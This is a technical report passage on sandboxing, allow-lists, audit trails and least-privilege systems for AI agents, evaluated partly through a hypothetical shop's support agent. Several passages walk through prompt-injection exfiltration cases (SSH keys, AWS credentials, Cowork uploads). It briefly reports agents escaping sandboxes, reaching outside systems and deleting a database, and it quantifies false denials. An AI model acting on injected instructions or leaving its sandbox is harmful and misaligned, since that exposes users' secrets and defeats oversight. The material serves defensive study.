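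Users of that version can choose an empty list of allowed hosts, a ready-made list of hosts for downloading software, or no restriction, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. Claude Code's cloud sessions also start with a default list, which users can extend, according to Anthropic's *Cloud environments*. GitHub's *Customize the agent firewall* describes a similar arrangement for Copilot, GitHub's coding agent.

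OpenAI's own staff use a list in the middle of this range. The company's *Running Codex safely* describes a policy that permits expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and asks for approval when a domain is unfamiliar.

### File limits and network limits on a stolen key

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced Claude Code's sandbox, argues that a sandbox needs both file limits and network limits. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out sensitive files such as SSH keys, which let their holder log in to servers. If the agent had network limits but no file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

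Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the project contains a hidden instruction to send her SSH key to an attacker's website. With no limits on its file or network access, the agent reads the key and sends it.

Now suppose she has only network limits. The agent can read the key, but the proxy blocks connections to the attacker's site. The agent can still write anywhere on her disk, so it adds a line to her shell startup file. When she opens a terminal the next morning, that line runs outside the sandbox, where the network limits don't apply, and sends the key to the attacker.

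File limits alone protect the key only if they make it unreadable. If they restrict writing but leave the whole disk readable, as Claude Code's sandbox does by default, the agent can read the key and send it out. Even if it can't read the key, it has to read the project to fix the bug, so it could send out the source code and any passwords in the project. Anthropic's point about keys therefore assumes that the agent can read widely, but its broader point holds for any private file the task requires.

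With both kinds of limit, a shell command cannot contact the attacker's site or add a line to the startup file. But if the agent can read the key, the key can still enter its context. The agent could then email the key through an MCP server, if it has access to one, because the server runs outside the sandbox. The developer should therefore deny access to the key in both the sandbox and the reading tool's rules, and limit what the other tools can send.

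Hiding the key can stop Git from downloading or publishing code. For other credentials, such as access tokens, Claude Code offers masking. The command receives a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real token only in requests to hosts the user has chosen. A hijacked agent gains nothing useful by copying the placeholder, but it can still use the token at those hosts while the session lasts, so the token's scope still matters.

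An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why the company doesn't leave these limits to the model. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine instructions, but one step told the agent to read the employee's AWS credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts.

The instruction came from the user, so Anthropic's safeguards, which check for departures from what the user wants, had nothing to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and outgoing traffic would have worked. But its default sandbox leaves the AWS credentials file readable, so only the network limit protects the credentials unless the user adds a rule to block access to the file.

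### When a permitted host is the way out

A domain allow-list restricts where data can go, but a permitted host may let anyone create an account and upload files. Claude Cowork had this weakness because its allow-list had to include Anthropic's servers, which Cowork needs to work. An outside party reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the list.

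Anthropic now calls an entry on the list a "capability grant", because permitting a host also permits everything a program can do there. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. The company added a second proxy, which decrypts traffic to Anthropic's servers and passes only requests that carry the token issued for that Cowork session. It placed this proxy inside the virtual machine where Claude's code runs, because the servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. This makes the proxy harder to protect from the code it restricts than if it ran outside the virtual machine.

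The same problem could affect the shop. Its mail service probably has thousands of other customers, and an attacker could be one of them. If the attacker hides the key to their own mail account in a support ticket, a hijacked agent with a shell could use that key to send order records out through a permitted host. The request wouldn't go through the refund or email tools. To prevent this, the shop can put a gateway in front of the mail service that adds the shop's own credential and rejects any other. It could also remove the shell, which the agent doesn't need to answer tickets.

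Claude Code's web version applies this idea to Git. The agent's sandbox never contains the user's real GitHub token. Git uses a limited credential to contact a proxy, which checks what the agent is trying to publish and whether it is going to the permitted branch (a separate line of work in the project). If the request passes, the proxy attaches the real token and sends it to GitHub. This permission is much narrower than adding `github.com` to the list of allowed addresses, which Anthropic warns can let data leak out.

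An allow-list that includes a few such hosts still makes theft harder. The attacker needs an account at a listed service and a way to get that account's key to the agent, or a page there that anyone can write to. But a builder should check whether strangers can store or publish anything on each host and, if they can, should count that host as an outward channel under Meta's Rule of Two.

Anthropic also draws a lesson about which components to trust. The virtual machine software and the operating system's own restrictions held in every case it describes, but the proxy it wrote itself failed. Other teams should expect the same, because widely used isolation software has been through years of attacks that a new proxy hasn't faced.

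An agent may also look for a gap without any attacker's help. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task. In mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents in their security tests had reached the real systems of outside organisations.

### Failed installs, blocked research and growing lists

The most common problem is that software fails to install. A package manager may need one host for its catalogue and another for the files, and an installation script may download something from a third. If the list of allowed hosts contains only the first, the installation stops partway. The agent may then spend many steps looking for a fault in code that is fine.

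Adding a host to the allowed list doesn't always let the agent reach it. In the user-forum thread *Codex internet access not working*, a developer's tests couldn't reach a financial service from Codex's cloud environment. Another user explained that requests in Node, a common system for running JavaScript, needed a setting that directs them to the proxy. A second report in the thread describes connections that kept failing even though the user had turned on internet access and listed the host. Many programs never use a proxy. Most database drivers, for example, connect directly, so they can't reach even a permitted database from Claude Code's sandbox.

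This matters for the shop because the order database is one of its three hosts. If the lookup tool runs as an ordinary service outside the sandbox, it can connect as usual and enforce its own limits. If the builder wants the agent to query the database from a sandboxed shell, the simplest fix is to exclude that command from the sandbox. The command then has no file or network limits, which is far more access than one database connection requires. Anthropic recommends allowing access to the missing folder or host where that is enough, and excluding only programs that can't run in the sandbox.

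Stronger isolation can also make a product less reliable. Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, and when the machine failed to start, the user couldn't ask the agent what was wrong. Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model outside the virtual machine and kept only the code execution inside. It says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits which files and hosts the code can reach.

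Restricting an agent to a list of approved websites hinders research more than coding, because nobody can predict which sites might answer a question. OpenAI's compromise is a search tool that returns pages from an index OpenAI maintains, so Codex doesn't have to fetch the live sites. A stranger can't get a new instruction to the agent just by editing a website that morning. OpenAI still tells users to distrust the results, since a page may have contained an instruction when it was indexed. The index may also lack recent information, so the shop's agent couldn't use it to find out where a parcel is today.

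For parcels, the shop could add the courier's website to the list, and it will probably get more requests like this, each easy to justify. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Network Security*, counts more than 70 hosts in OpenAI's ready-made list for downloading software, including services that host code and packages. Such a list still blocks a website an attacker has just set up, but it does much less against an attacker who can publish a package or open a repository on one of the listed services, especially if the agent may also upload.

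Wildcards broaden an allowlist faster than individual entries do. One entry covering every subdomain of a large hosting company may allow thousands of customers' sites. In Codex, a single asterisk permits every public host that the user hasn't explicitly denied. A builder whose list is that broad should probably stop maintaining it and instead limit the agent's access to private data, for example by running the agent on a disposable machine that holds none.

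Several features slow this growth. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent lists the hosts each command needs, and a second model reviews the command and hosts together. Approved hosts are available only while that command runs, so a one-off download doesn't leave a permanent entry. When the firewall has blocked a request, Copilot adds a warning to its proposed code change so the reviewer can see what the agent was missing.

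Fewer permission prompts also reduce the temptation to approve everything. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84% in its internal use, because commands inside the boundary can run without approval.

Silverlock suggests reviewing the list against records of past tasks. If agents haven't used an entry in many successful runs, the system proposes removing it. If a refusal keeps coinciding with failed tasks, it proposes an addition, which the policy's owner must approve. The number of refusals alone is weak evidence for adding a host. A host may appear in the log a hundred times because customers keep asking about their parcels, or because one injected instruction repeatedly makes the agent try to send customers' addresses there.

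## What must a record of the agent's actions contain?

The shop needs records of what its agent tried to do and what the host refused so that it can review an allow-list against past tasks. It also needs them when a customer disputes a refund or a stranger obtains someone's address.

An audit trail has a structured entry for each tool call, including who authorised it and whether the host allowed it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, 2026) adds that the trail should be chronological and should reveal tampering, so that an organisation can reconstruct "what changed, when, and who authorized it". A chat transcript is a poor substitute because, if the agent writes "I've refunded your kettle", the transcript doesn't show whether the payment went through, for how much, or under which credential. Microsoft calls a log of only the model's responses useless for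 forensics.

Named fields also make a log much easier to search. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) simulated an incident and searched for the policy check on one destructive command. A text search of a plain log returned 79 entries, one of which was correct. A search on the relevant field returned only that entry. They wrote the incident and the queries themselves and didn't test a mature audit product, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

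### Two records from one ticket

Suppose ticket 8841 asks for a $38 refund on a broken kettle and also hides a line telling the agent to collect other customers' details. The agent reads the ticket, looks up the order, pays the refund and then tries to open someone else's order. The host writes a record for each call. The third and fourth look like this:

| Field | Allowed call | Denied call |
|---|---|---|
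| **Call** | 8841-3 | 8841-4 |
| **Preceding call** | 8841-2 | 8841-3 |
| **Time** | 2026-10-05, 10:12:07 UTC | 2026-10-05, 10:12:31 UTC |
| **Human principal** | Customer 5127, sender of the ticket | Customer 5127, sender of the ticket |
| **Agent and version** | support-agent 2.3 | support-agent 2.3 |
| **Task** | Ticket 8841 | Ticket 8841 |
| **Tool** | Refund | Order lookup |
| **Arguments** | Order 30418, $38 | Order 30419 |
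| **Resource** | Shop's payment account | Order database |
| **Credential used** | Refund role, session "ticket-8841" | None; the host refused before attaching one |
| **Decision and reason** | Allowed: first refund on this order, under $50 (rules v14) | Refused: order belongs to another customer (rules v14) |
| **Result summary** | Paid; order status changed to "refunded" | Nothing sent, nothing changed |

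The human principal is the person the agent acts for. Here customer 5127 asked for the refund, and version 14 of the shop's rules allowed the agent to pay it without staff approval. The record identifies her account, but someone else may have been using it.

The allowed call moved $38 and changed the status of one order. The denied call changed nothing and never reached the order database, so the database's log doesn't include it and only the host's record shows that the agent tried.

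An investigator searches for ticket 8841 to find out what else the agent did during the task, and gets all four calls. The preceding-call field shows their order. If the last lookup had succeeded, the shop could have used the same search to find out which customer to warn.

The chain is harder to follow when one agent passes work to another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving each task its own identifier and recording it with the identifiers of the calling task and the whole workflow. Microsoft recommends passing such identifiers to the service that receives the call.

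Some other fields are also worth recording. The sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) includes both the model and the agent's software version, since either can change the agent's behaviour. Bindschaedler and colleagues record the call the model proposed separately from the call that ran, since the two can differ, for example when the host adds the customer number to a lookup. They also store a fingerprint of each document the agent used, which would let the shop check later whether someone had edited the ticket.

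### When many agents share a role

Now suppose the shop runs ten agents under one broad role, and the payment provider's log shows a $400 refund by "shop-agent". Any of the ten could have made it, for any ticket open at the time. Staff can try to match the refund's time against the host's records, but they would be guessing if several agents were paying refunds at once.

Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for cases where an agent's call has a valid credential and passes every formal check, but nobody can trace it to a task that a person authorised. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity company Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

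Session names close part of the gap. In CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests, the entry for a request made with a temporary credential includes both the role and the session name, as the example in AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* shows. If the host names each session after its ticket, the entry contains `assumed-role/refund/ticket-8841` instead of `assumed-role/shop-agent/session`. An administrator can also require a particular session name from anyone who uses the role, according to AWS's *Now easily identify the identity responsible for the actions performed* (2020).

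A label called source identity identifies the person or application behind a session, and it stays the same when one role takes on another. Nobody can change it during the session, according to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*. Before this feature existed, finding the person could mean piecing together several log entries from different accounts (AWS, 2021).

With a delegated identity, the host passes on the identity of a logged-in employee, and CloudTrail records her user ID with every action taken under the role, according to AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions*. The shop could use this when an employee asks the agent to pay a large refund. Customers have no such accounts, so the record has to identify their requests by ticket number.

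The host must set all these labels itself. If the model could choose the session name, an injected instruction could make it attribute a refund to the wrong ticket.

Even a perfect chain of identities doesn't prove intent. Surapani and colleagues point out that a digital signature shows who held the key, but not that a person intended the particular action that followed. The invoice agent that renewed a software subscription could have left a perfect trail back to an employee who never asked for a renewal.

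### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

A hijacked agent that can edit its own log can erase the evidence of what it did. Most agents write their logs to a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) contrasts this with an ordinary computer, where the core of the operating system writes the audit trail, not the program being audited.

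The shop's host should therefore send each record to a separate, append-only store, where the host can add new entries but can't change or delete old ones. The agent should have no credential for that store and no way to reach the host's credential.

Hashes can reveal changes that get past this protection. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

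previous hash in entry 4 = H(entry 3).

If someone changes $38 to $380 in entry 3, that entry's hash no longer matches the copy stored in entry 4. They could correct entry 4, but that changes entry 4's own hash, so they would also have to correct entry 5, and so on to the end of the log. An attacker who controls the whole log can do this, so the shop has to keep a recent hash somewhere the attacker can't reach.

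Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one, on a simulated log of 10,000 entries. The chain revealed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions they tried. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. Adding a combined hash for every batch of 100 entries revealed those changes too. Neither method detected a second, internally consistent history that branched off from the original, but comparing the log with hashes published on a blockchain detected it every time.

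They estimate that publishing the hashes would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost network. For a company's internal audits, they consider hash chains and write-once storage sufficient. A public blockchain is more useful when two organisations in a dispute never agreed on who should hold the evidence.

A hash chain protects only the entries that are in the log. If the agent's software never records a refund, the remaining entries still form a valid chain. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and false entries. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

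The best place to write the record is therefore a gateway that every call must pass through. The shop should also compare its log with those of the services it uses. If the payment provider lists 212 refunds for a day and the shop has 211 records, either a refund bypassed the gateway or the recorder failed.

### The agent's explanation of itself

Guidance differs on whether to log the model's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to record it, including rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because reasoning text varies between models and versions, it may contain private information, and some model providers may forbid customers to log it.

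The agent's account of its reasons is not evidence of what caused the action, even if the host logs it. The "confession" at PocketOS was one such account. An attacker can also supply the explanation. For example, the hidden line in ticket 8841 could tell the agent to describe the extra lookup as a fraud check.

An explanation can still suggest where to look. An investigator could test it by rerunning the task on copies of the data, several times with the hidden line and several times without. If the agent tries to open the other order only when the line is present, that is good evidence that the line caused the attempt. The investigator can run this test only if the shop kept a copy of what the agent read.

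### Finding permissions that nobody uses

The same log can help the shop narrow its roles. A reviewer lists every permission a role holds and crosses off those that appear in its allowed calls. The remaining permissions are candidates for removal.

Suppose the refund role can create a refund, cancel a refund and change the bank account that receives the shop's earnings. Over 90 days, the agent created 4,000 refunds and never used the other two permissions. The shop should remove the bank-account permission immediately, because the agent could never need it to handle a support ticket.

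Cancelling is different. The agent needs it when a refund goes to the wrong order, which happens, say, once a year on average. If these mistakes occur at random, the chance that a 90-day log contains none is

e^(−90/365) ≈ 78%.

Even a full year's log would have a 37% chance of containing no cancellations, so the reviewer should ask someone who knows the job before removing the permission. The shop could remove cancellation from the standing role and let staff grant it for a single ticket, which would delay about one customer a year.

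This method works badly for shared roles. If four tools share a role, a permission that only the email tool uses won't be listed as a candidate for removal, even though the other three don't need it. A log also covers only the agent's job as it was at the time, and Microsoft advises getting new approval whenever the agent's workflow changes materially.

### Storage, privacy and speed

Basic records take little time or storage. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the complete system added a median of about 48 microseconds per entry, and each entry took 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain log. A shop that handled 2,000 tickets a day with six calls each would store about 6 megabytes a day. Full tool results can take far more space. Surapani and colleagues say that the records that trace which information led to which action take the most resources to keep and search. One option they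 describe is to keep these in full only for high-risk actions.

Privacy is a bigger problem. If the host logs an order lookup before filtering it, the log will contain the home address that the filter keeps from the agent. A thief who gets into the log can then read the address without going through the agent. The shop should record a short summary of each result by default and limit who can read more detailed records.

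For cases where investigators need the full content, Bindschaedler and colleagues propose encrypting it and storing it apart from the hashes, with a separate key for each entry. An auditor investigating three calls out of a thousand would receive only the keys for those three.

A log of command arguments can contain secrets, such as a database password that the agent typed into a shell command. The host should redact secrets before it writes the entry, though secret scanners miss some. It should also identify credentials by name without copying the tokens.

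A record also doesn't stop any action by itself. At PocketOS, a complete log would have helped only after the deletion. A program that monitors the log can sometimes limit further damage, for example by pausing ticket 8841 as soon as the host refuses the lookup. The host should record each proposed call before sending it and add the result afterwards. Otherwise, a crash just after a payment is sent could leave no record of it.

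### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, which can include agents used in employment, education or essential services, depending on their purpose. An agent that ranked job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but the shop's refund agent probably would not.

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and must help the provider (which develops the system) and the deployer (which uses it) monitor the system. For remote biometric identification, the article lists minimum contents, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result.

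The Act has no such list for other systems. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* argues that a company can follow Article 12 without keeping the records needed to settle a particular claim about its agent. Surapani and colleagues note that the Act also doesn't require hash chains or any other architecture.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers.

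None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A system already on the market or in use by the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly from that date. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

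## How much finished work do restrictions cost?

The shop's audit trail lists every call the host refused, but it can't show whether those refusals were worth making. A limit that stops a thief may also leave a customer without an answer, so the shop has to measure both.

### Six measures

| Measure | What it counts | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| **Task success without attack** | Ordinary tasks that the agent completes correctly | Tickets resolved on a normal day |
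| **Task success under attack** | Tasks that it completes although it has read a planted instruction | A correct refund on a ticket with a hidden line |
| **Attack success** | Attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted | Other customers' details sent to a stranger |
| **False denials** | Refusals of actions that the task needed | No access to the courier's website |
| **Added delay** | Extra time that the controls take | A second model reviewing each refund |
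| **Human approvals** | Decisions that a person has to make | Refunds of more than $50 |

An agent that refuses every task has an attack success rate of zero, so attack success rates mean little unless task success rates are reported with them. A test also has to count finished tasks and successful attacks separately, because an agent can answer a customer's question and leak her data in the same run.

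Surapani and colleagues say researchers have no agreed criteria for judging least-privilege systems. They propose counting false denials, delay and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks, and checking that a system works with existing login systems and preserves the audit trail.

The attack success rate also doesn't measure how much damage each attack does, as *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* points out. A hijacked agent that drafts an incorrect message counts the same as one that deletes a code repository. The shop's $50 refund cap doesn't make the agent harder to fool, so it might greatly reduce the loss from each attack without changing the attack success rate.

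### What AgentDojo does and doesn't test

Many of the published results come from AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks and 629 versions of those tasks with an attack added. In a typical case, which is close to the shop's own problem, the agent opens a file for the user and finds an instruction to send money to the attacker.

AgentDojo's accounts and services are simulated, so we can learn little from a good score about expired tokens, failed installations or missing hosts. Its tasks are also much shorter than a coding job that runs for hours. The standard attacks don't adapt to the defence, and no test case covers an agent deleting the wrong database without an attacker, as happened at PocketOS.

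Many of these tests also used old models. In the Trajectory Labs evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, attacks on Anthropic's newest models succeeded in 0.09% of attempts on average, even with permission checks bypassed, though nobody had adapted the attacks to those models. If a model already resists most planted instructions, a permission system has fewer attacks left to stop and may still block just as much legitimate work. The case for strict limits then depends more on the agent's own mistakes and on attackers who adapt, which AgentDojo's standard tests leave out.

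### Rules written for each task

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a separate policy for each task, listing the permitted tools and the arguments each may take. Fixed code checks every call against this policy and refuses anything that isn't listed.

In one example, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice says. The initial policy permits only a search for that email. Alice's email asks the agent to summarize the user's recent messages and post the summary to her Slack account, so the policy model proposes allowing three more tools. A solver, fixed code that compares the old and new rules, finds that the proposal would allow calls the old policy refused. It classifies the change as an expansion, which needs approval.

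Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy model generates a proposed rule that allows messages only to that name. The rule takes effect immediately because it narrows the policy. The agent then reads the recent emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The policy doesn't permit sending email, so the call fails, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

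Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, while task success stayed about the same on both. In the main tests, the system automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions. The results therefore show that the model wrote good policies, but they don't test the guarantee that an agent can't gain permissions without approval.

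Shi and colleagues also compared several ways of handling expansions. Refusing every expansion let slightly fewer attacks through than approving every one. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Freezing the first policy did worse than automatic approval on both task success and security, because the first policy can't include anything the agent learns later.

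Only 6% of policy updates expanded the agent's access, so a reviewer would have had little to do for most updates. The number of requests in a task would still grow with the number of updates. If a long task needed 50 updates, its user would see three requests on average.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies, and that injected text may lead an update to relax those policies. The solver prevents the second problem only if whoever reviews the expansion of permissions rejects it. Some attacks are hard for anyone to recognise. For example, most of Progent's failures on ASB involved a malicious tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate one.

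The comparison also included a simpler filter, in which a model picks the relevant tools before the agent starts. It reduced task success more than Progent did and let more attacks through, because it either allows a tool with any arguments or removes it entirely. A similar filter did not reduce task success in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls*, so a builder who already has one should test it on their own tasks before replacing it with a more complex one.

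### Choosing among scopes that already exist

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the OAuth scopes that services already offer instead of writing new rules. It treats each scope as a group of tool calls, and counts a scope that covers more tools as broader. The agent submits a plan for the user's request, and a solver finds the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan. If the user hasn't yet granted one of those scopes, MiniScope prompts her for permission, much as a phone does before an app uses the camera. Fixed code then checks every call, and the agent never holds her credentials.

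However, the agent supplies the plan, and a hijacked agent can supply a bad one. MiniScope would find the smallest set of scopes for the attacker's plan and rely on the user to refuse it. It also can't stop extra calls within a scope the user has granted, so an agent allowed to send one email can send others.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests to ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. Language models wrote the requests, because few records of real use are public. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time (the paper's introduction gives 1–7%). When language models chose the permissions instead of the solver, proprietary models scored 70–83% for optimality and open-source models scored 20–34%. These scores favour the solver for any choice that can be reduced to a calculation.

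The burden on users was heavier. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the kind of user. Zhu and colleagues evaluated the size of the permissions, the delay and the user's effort, but not the share of tasks finished, so the effect on finished work is unknown.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that MiniScope doesn't discuss whether its smallest set of permissions is unique. For example, an agent could find a meeting's date in the user's calendar or in her mailbox. Neither permission includes the other, so the solver's choice depends on the weight it assigns to each. The user may care much more about one of them.

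### Hiding tools until the agent needs them

Some systems limit which tools the agent can see at each step. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) starts by listing the agent's tools, since an agent that lacks a tool it needs can't finish the job. The software reads the agent's code, tries out each tool and labels those that make lasting changes as high-risk. Across 500 test configurations, it missed 0.3% of the tools and listed none that didn't exist.

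The low-risk tools stay available while the agent works. A high-risk tool becomes available only in a step where the agent requests it, and a second model must approve the call. If the agent requests a lookup and a payment together, the payment must happen in a later step.

When a hijacked agent requests only a payment, the filter makes the payment tool available, and only the second model can block the payment. That model receives a summary of the task's progress, so the agent's reasoning can't influence its decision. But the summary uses the results of earlier tool calls, and an attacker's text in those results might influence the decision.

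Betser and colleagues report that AgenTRIM greatly reduced attack success on AgentDojo while keeping task success high. Tasks took about 1.85 times as long with AgenTRIM. They took three to nine times as long with two rival systems, CaMeL and AgentArmor, according to those systems' own papers.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes risk-aware causal gating, which sets stricter conditions. The agent sees a risky tool only if the tool is on the chosen route to the goal and a trusted step has already established that its use is authorised. For instance, the tool for sending email stays hidden until such a step has confirmed the recipient. An injected instruction can't make the agent call a tool that the host doesn't offer.

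To choose a route, the system gives each one a score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk.

Each route's score is its number of steps plus λ times its total risk, and the system picks the route with the lowest score. The builder sets λ. A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. For example, a task might take either four low-risk steps or one high-risk step. The low-risk route scores 4 whatever λ is. If λ is 2, the high-risk route scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the system picks the low-risk route. If λ is 0.5, the high-risk route scores 3 and the system picks it, but if nothing has authorised the high-risk tool, the system keeps it hidden and the task can fail.

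Iyer and Babu saw this happen in RiskGate, their benchmark of 182 tasks involving calendars, email and files. With λ at 2, the agent completed every task. With λ at 0.5, it completed 89%, and half of the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool failed because the agent never saw the tool. No attack succeeded at either setting, so a builder who measured only attacks would not have noticed the failures.

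The main agent in this test was a simple program that obeyed any injected instruction it could. With all tools visible, every attack succeeded, but the agent completed every task, so the tasks were probably too easy to reveal smaller losses in completed work. Iyer and Babu then ran seven real language models. A filter that ignored risk let 25% of attacks through with every model, and causal gating let none through. The test forced the models to choose a tool wherever the software supported forcing a choice, which may help explain why seven very different models produced identical results.

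The protection also depends on where an authorisation comes from. Iyer and Babu found that the defence collapses if the text of an email can mark its own recipient as confirmed, because an attacker can then make the hidden tool appear. At the shop, a refund's authorisation would have to come from the order database, not the customer's message.

*SkillScope* (2026) applies similar limits to skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. It found that 6,590 of 68,312 skills, just under 10%, were over-privileged. Its restrictions cut the number of over-privileged actions that ran by 88.56% while preserving completion of legitimate tasks.

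### Comparing the four systems

| System | What chooses the permissions | Effect on attacks | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Progent** | A model writes rules for each task | From 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo | Little change in task success; 6% of policy updates need approval |
| **MiniScope** | A solver picks scopes and the user approves them | Not one of its three main measures | 1–6% more time; confirmation rate of 18–60% in a simulation |
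| **AgenTRIM** | A filter and a second model | Large reduction on AgentDojo | About 1.85 times the running time |
| **Causal gating** | Fixed rules about risk and authorisation | From 100% to 0% on RiskGate | No lost tasks at λ = 2; 11% lost at λ = 0.5 |

Readers can't use this table to rank the systems, because each team tested its own design and attack success rates vary widely between tests, even on the same benchmark. Without a defence, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time in Shi and colleagues' test, 44.35% in the AgentSandbox study and 57.69% in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' test. A gap of two or three points between systems from different papers therefore means little. A fall from 39.9% to 1.0% within one test is much better evidence that a design works, at least against those attacks.

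The results show that narrow permissions need not reduce finished work much when the policy can adapt to the task, but they aren't evidence that a fixed role written months earlier by a busy administrator would do as well. Few deployments run a solver and a policy model on every request.

### How small refusals add up

A low rate of false denials can still interrupt many long tasks. Let p be the chance that the system wrongly refuses a step, and n the number of steps. If the refusals are independent and any one of them stops the task until a person steps in, the share of tasks that finish unattended is

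(1 − p)^n.

For 40 steps and a 1% rate, this is 0.99^40, or about 67%. At 0.1%, it is about 96%.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports two error rates, measured on 10,000 real tool calls by the company's staff. Auto mode's quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second check, which reviews whatever the first one flags, reduced the rate to 0.4%. The table applies the formula to both rates.

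| False denials per step | 10 steps | 40 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **8.5%** | 41% | 3% | Almost none |
| **1%** | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| **0.4%** | 96% | 85% | 45% |
| **0.1%** | 99% | 96% | 82% |

A control that seems harmless in a ten-step demonstration can interrupt most 200-step jobs. For 95% of 40-step tasks to finish unattended, a system can wrongly refuse at most about one step in 780.

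In practice, false denials cluster in certain tasks. If the courier's website is missing from the allow-list, every attempt to reach it is denied, and all of those denials come from tickets about parcels. If 1% of steps are wrongly denied, a 40-step task has 0.4 false denials on average. If they always come in groups of four, only 10% of tasks have any, and 90% finish unattended, compared with 67% if denials were independent. But retrying the interrupted tasks won't help, because the same tickets will fail until someone changes the list.

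The formula also assumes that the agent can't recover from a refusal. In Claude Code's auto mode, a refusal returns to the agent with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer method. If the agent recovers from nine in ten false denials, a 1% false-denial rate stops no more tasks than a 0.1% rate would without recovery, and 96% of 40-step tasks finish. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode asks the user, or ends the run if nobody is there to answer. A builder should therefore test what happens after a refusal as well as how often refusals occur. An agent looking for another method may choose a tool with wider access.

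The second check kept false denials low by letting more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases where an agent overstepped its instructions, the first check alone missed 6.6%, and the two together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be quite different, but the trade-off is clear. Anthropic says auto mode is a big improvement for people who had turned off permission checks and arguably worse for those who review every action carefully.

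A count of refusals can't show which of them were right. In its August 2026 post, Anthropic reports that auto mode refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, and takes this as evidence that the check is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But if auto mode wrongly refused 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 such actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one refusal. The Gusto figure could therefore reflect useful protection, or it could come entirely from false denials.

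### What approval prompts cost

A system that asks a person whenever it is unsure can avoid false denials, but this takes up the person's time, and the work waits until they answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that under the product's default permissions, a user can't start a large task and walk away, because the agent keeps asking for approval.

Users of Claude Code accepted 93% of its permission prompts. Parkinson and colleagues cite this figure, which comes from Anthropic's post on how it built auto mode. By August 2026 the figure had risen to 97%. The approval rate could be high because people had stopped reading the prompts or because nearly all the commands were safe, so it doesn't show how many dangerous commands users approved.

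Anthropic later measured this more directly. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose. People may be more careful with their company's database. The decline during a session is still good evidence of approval fatigue, because the same conditions applied at the start.

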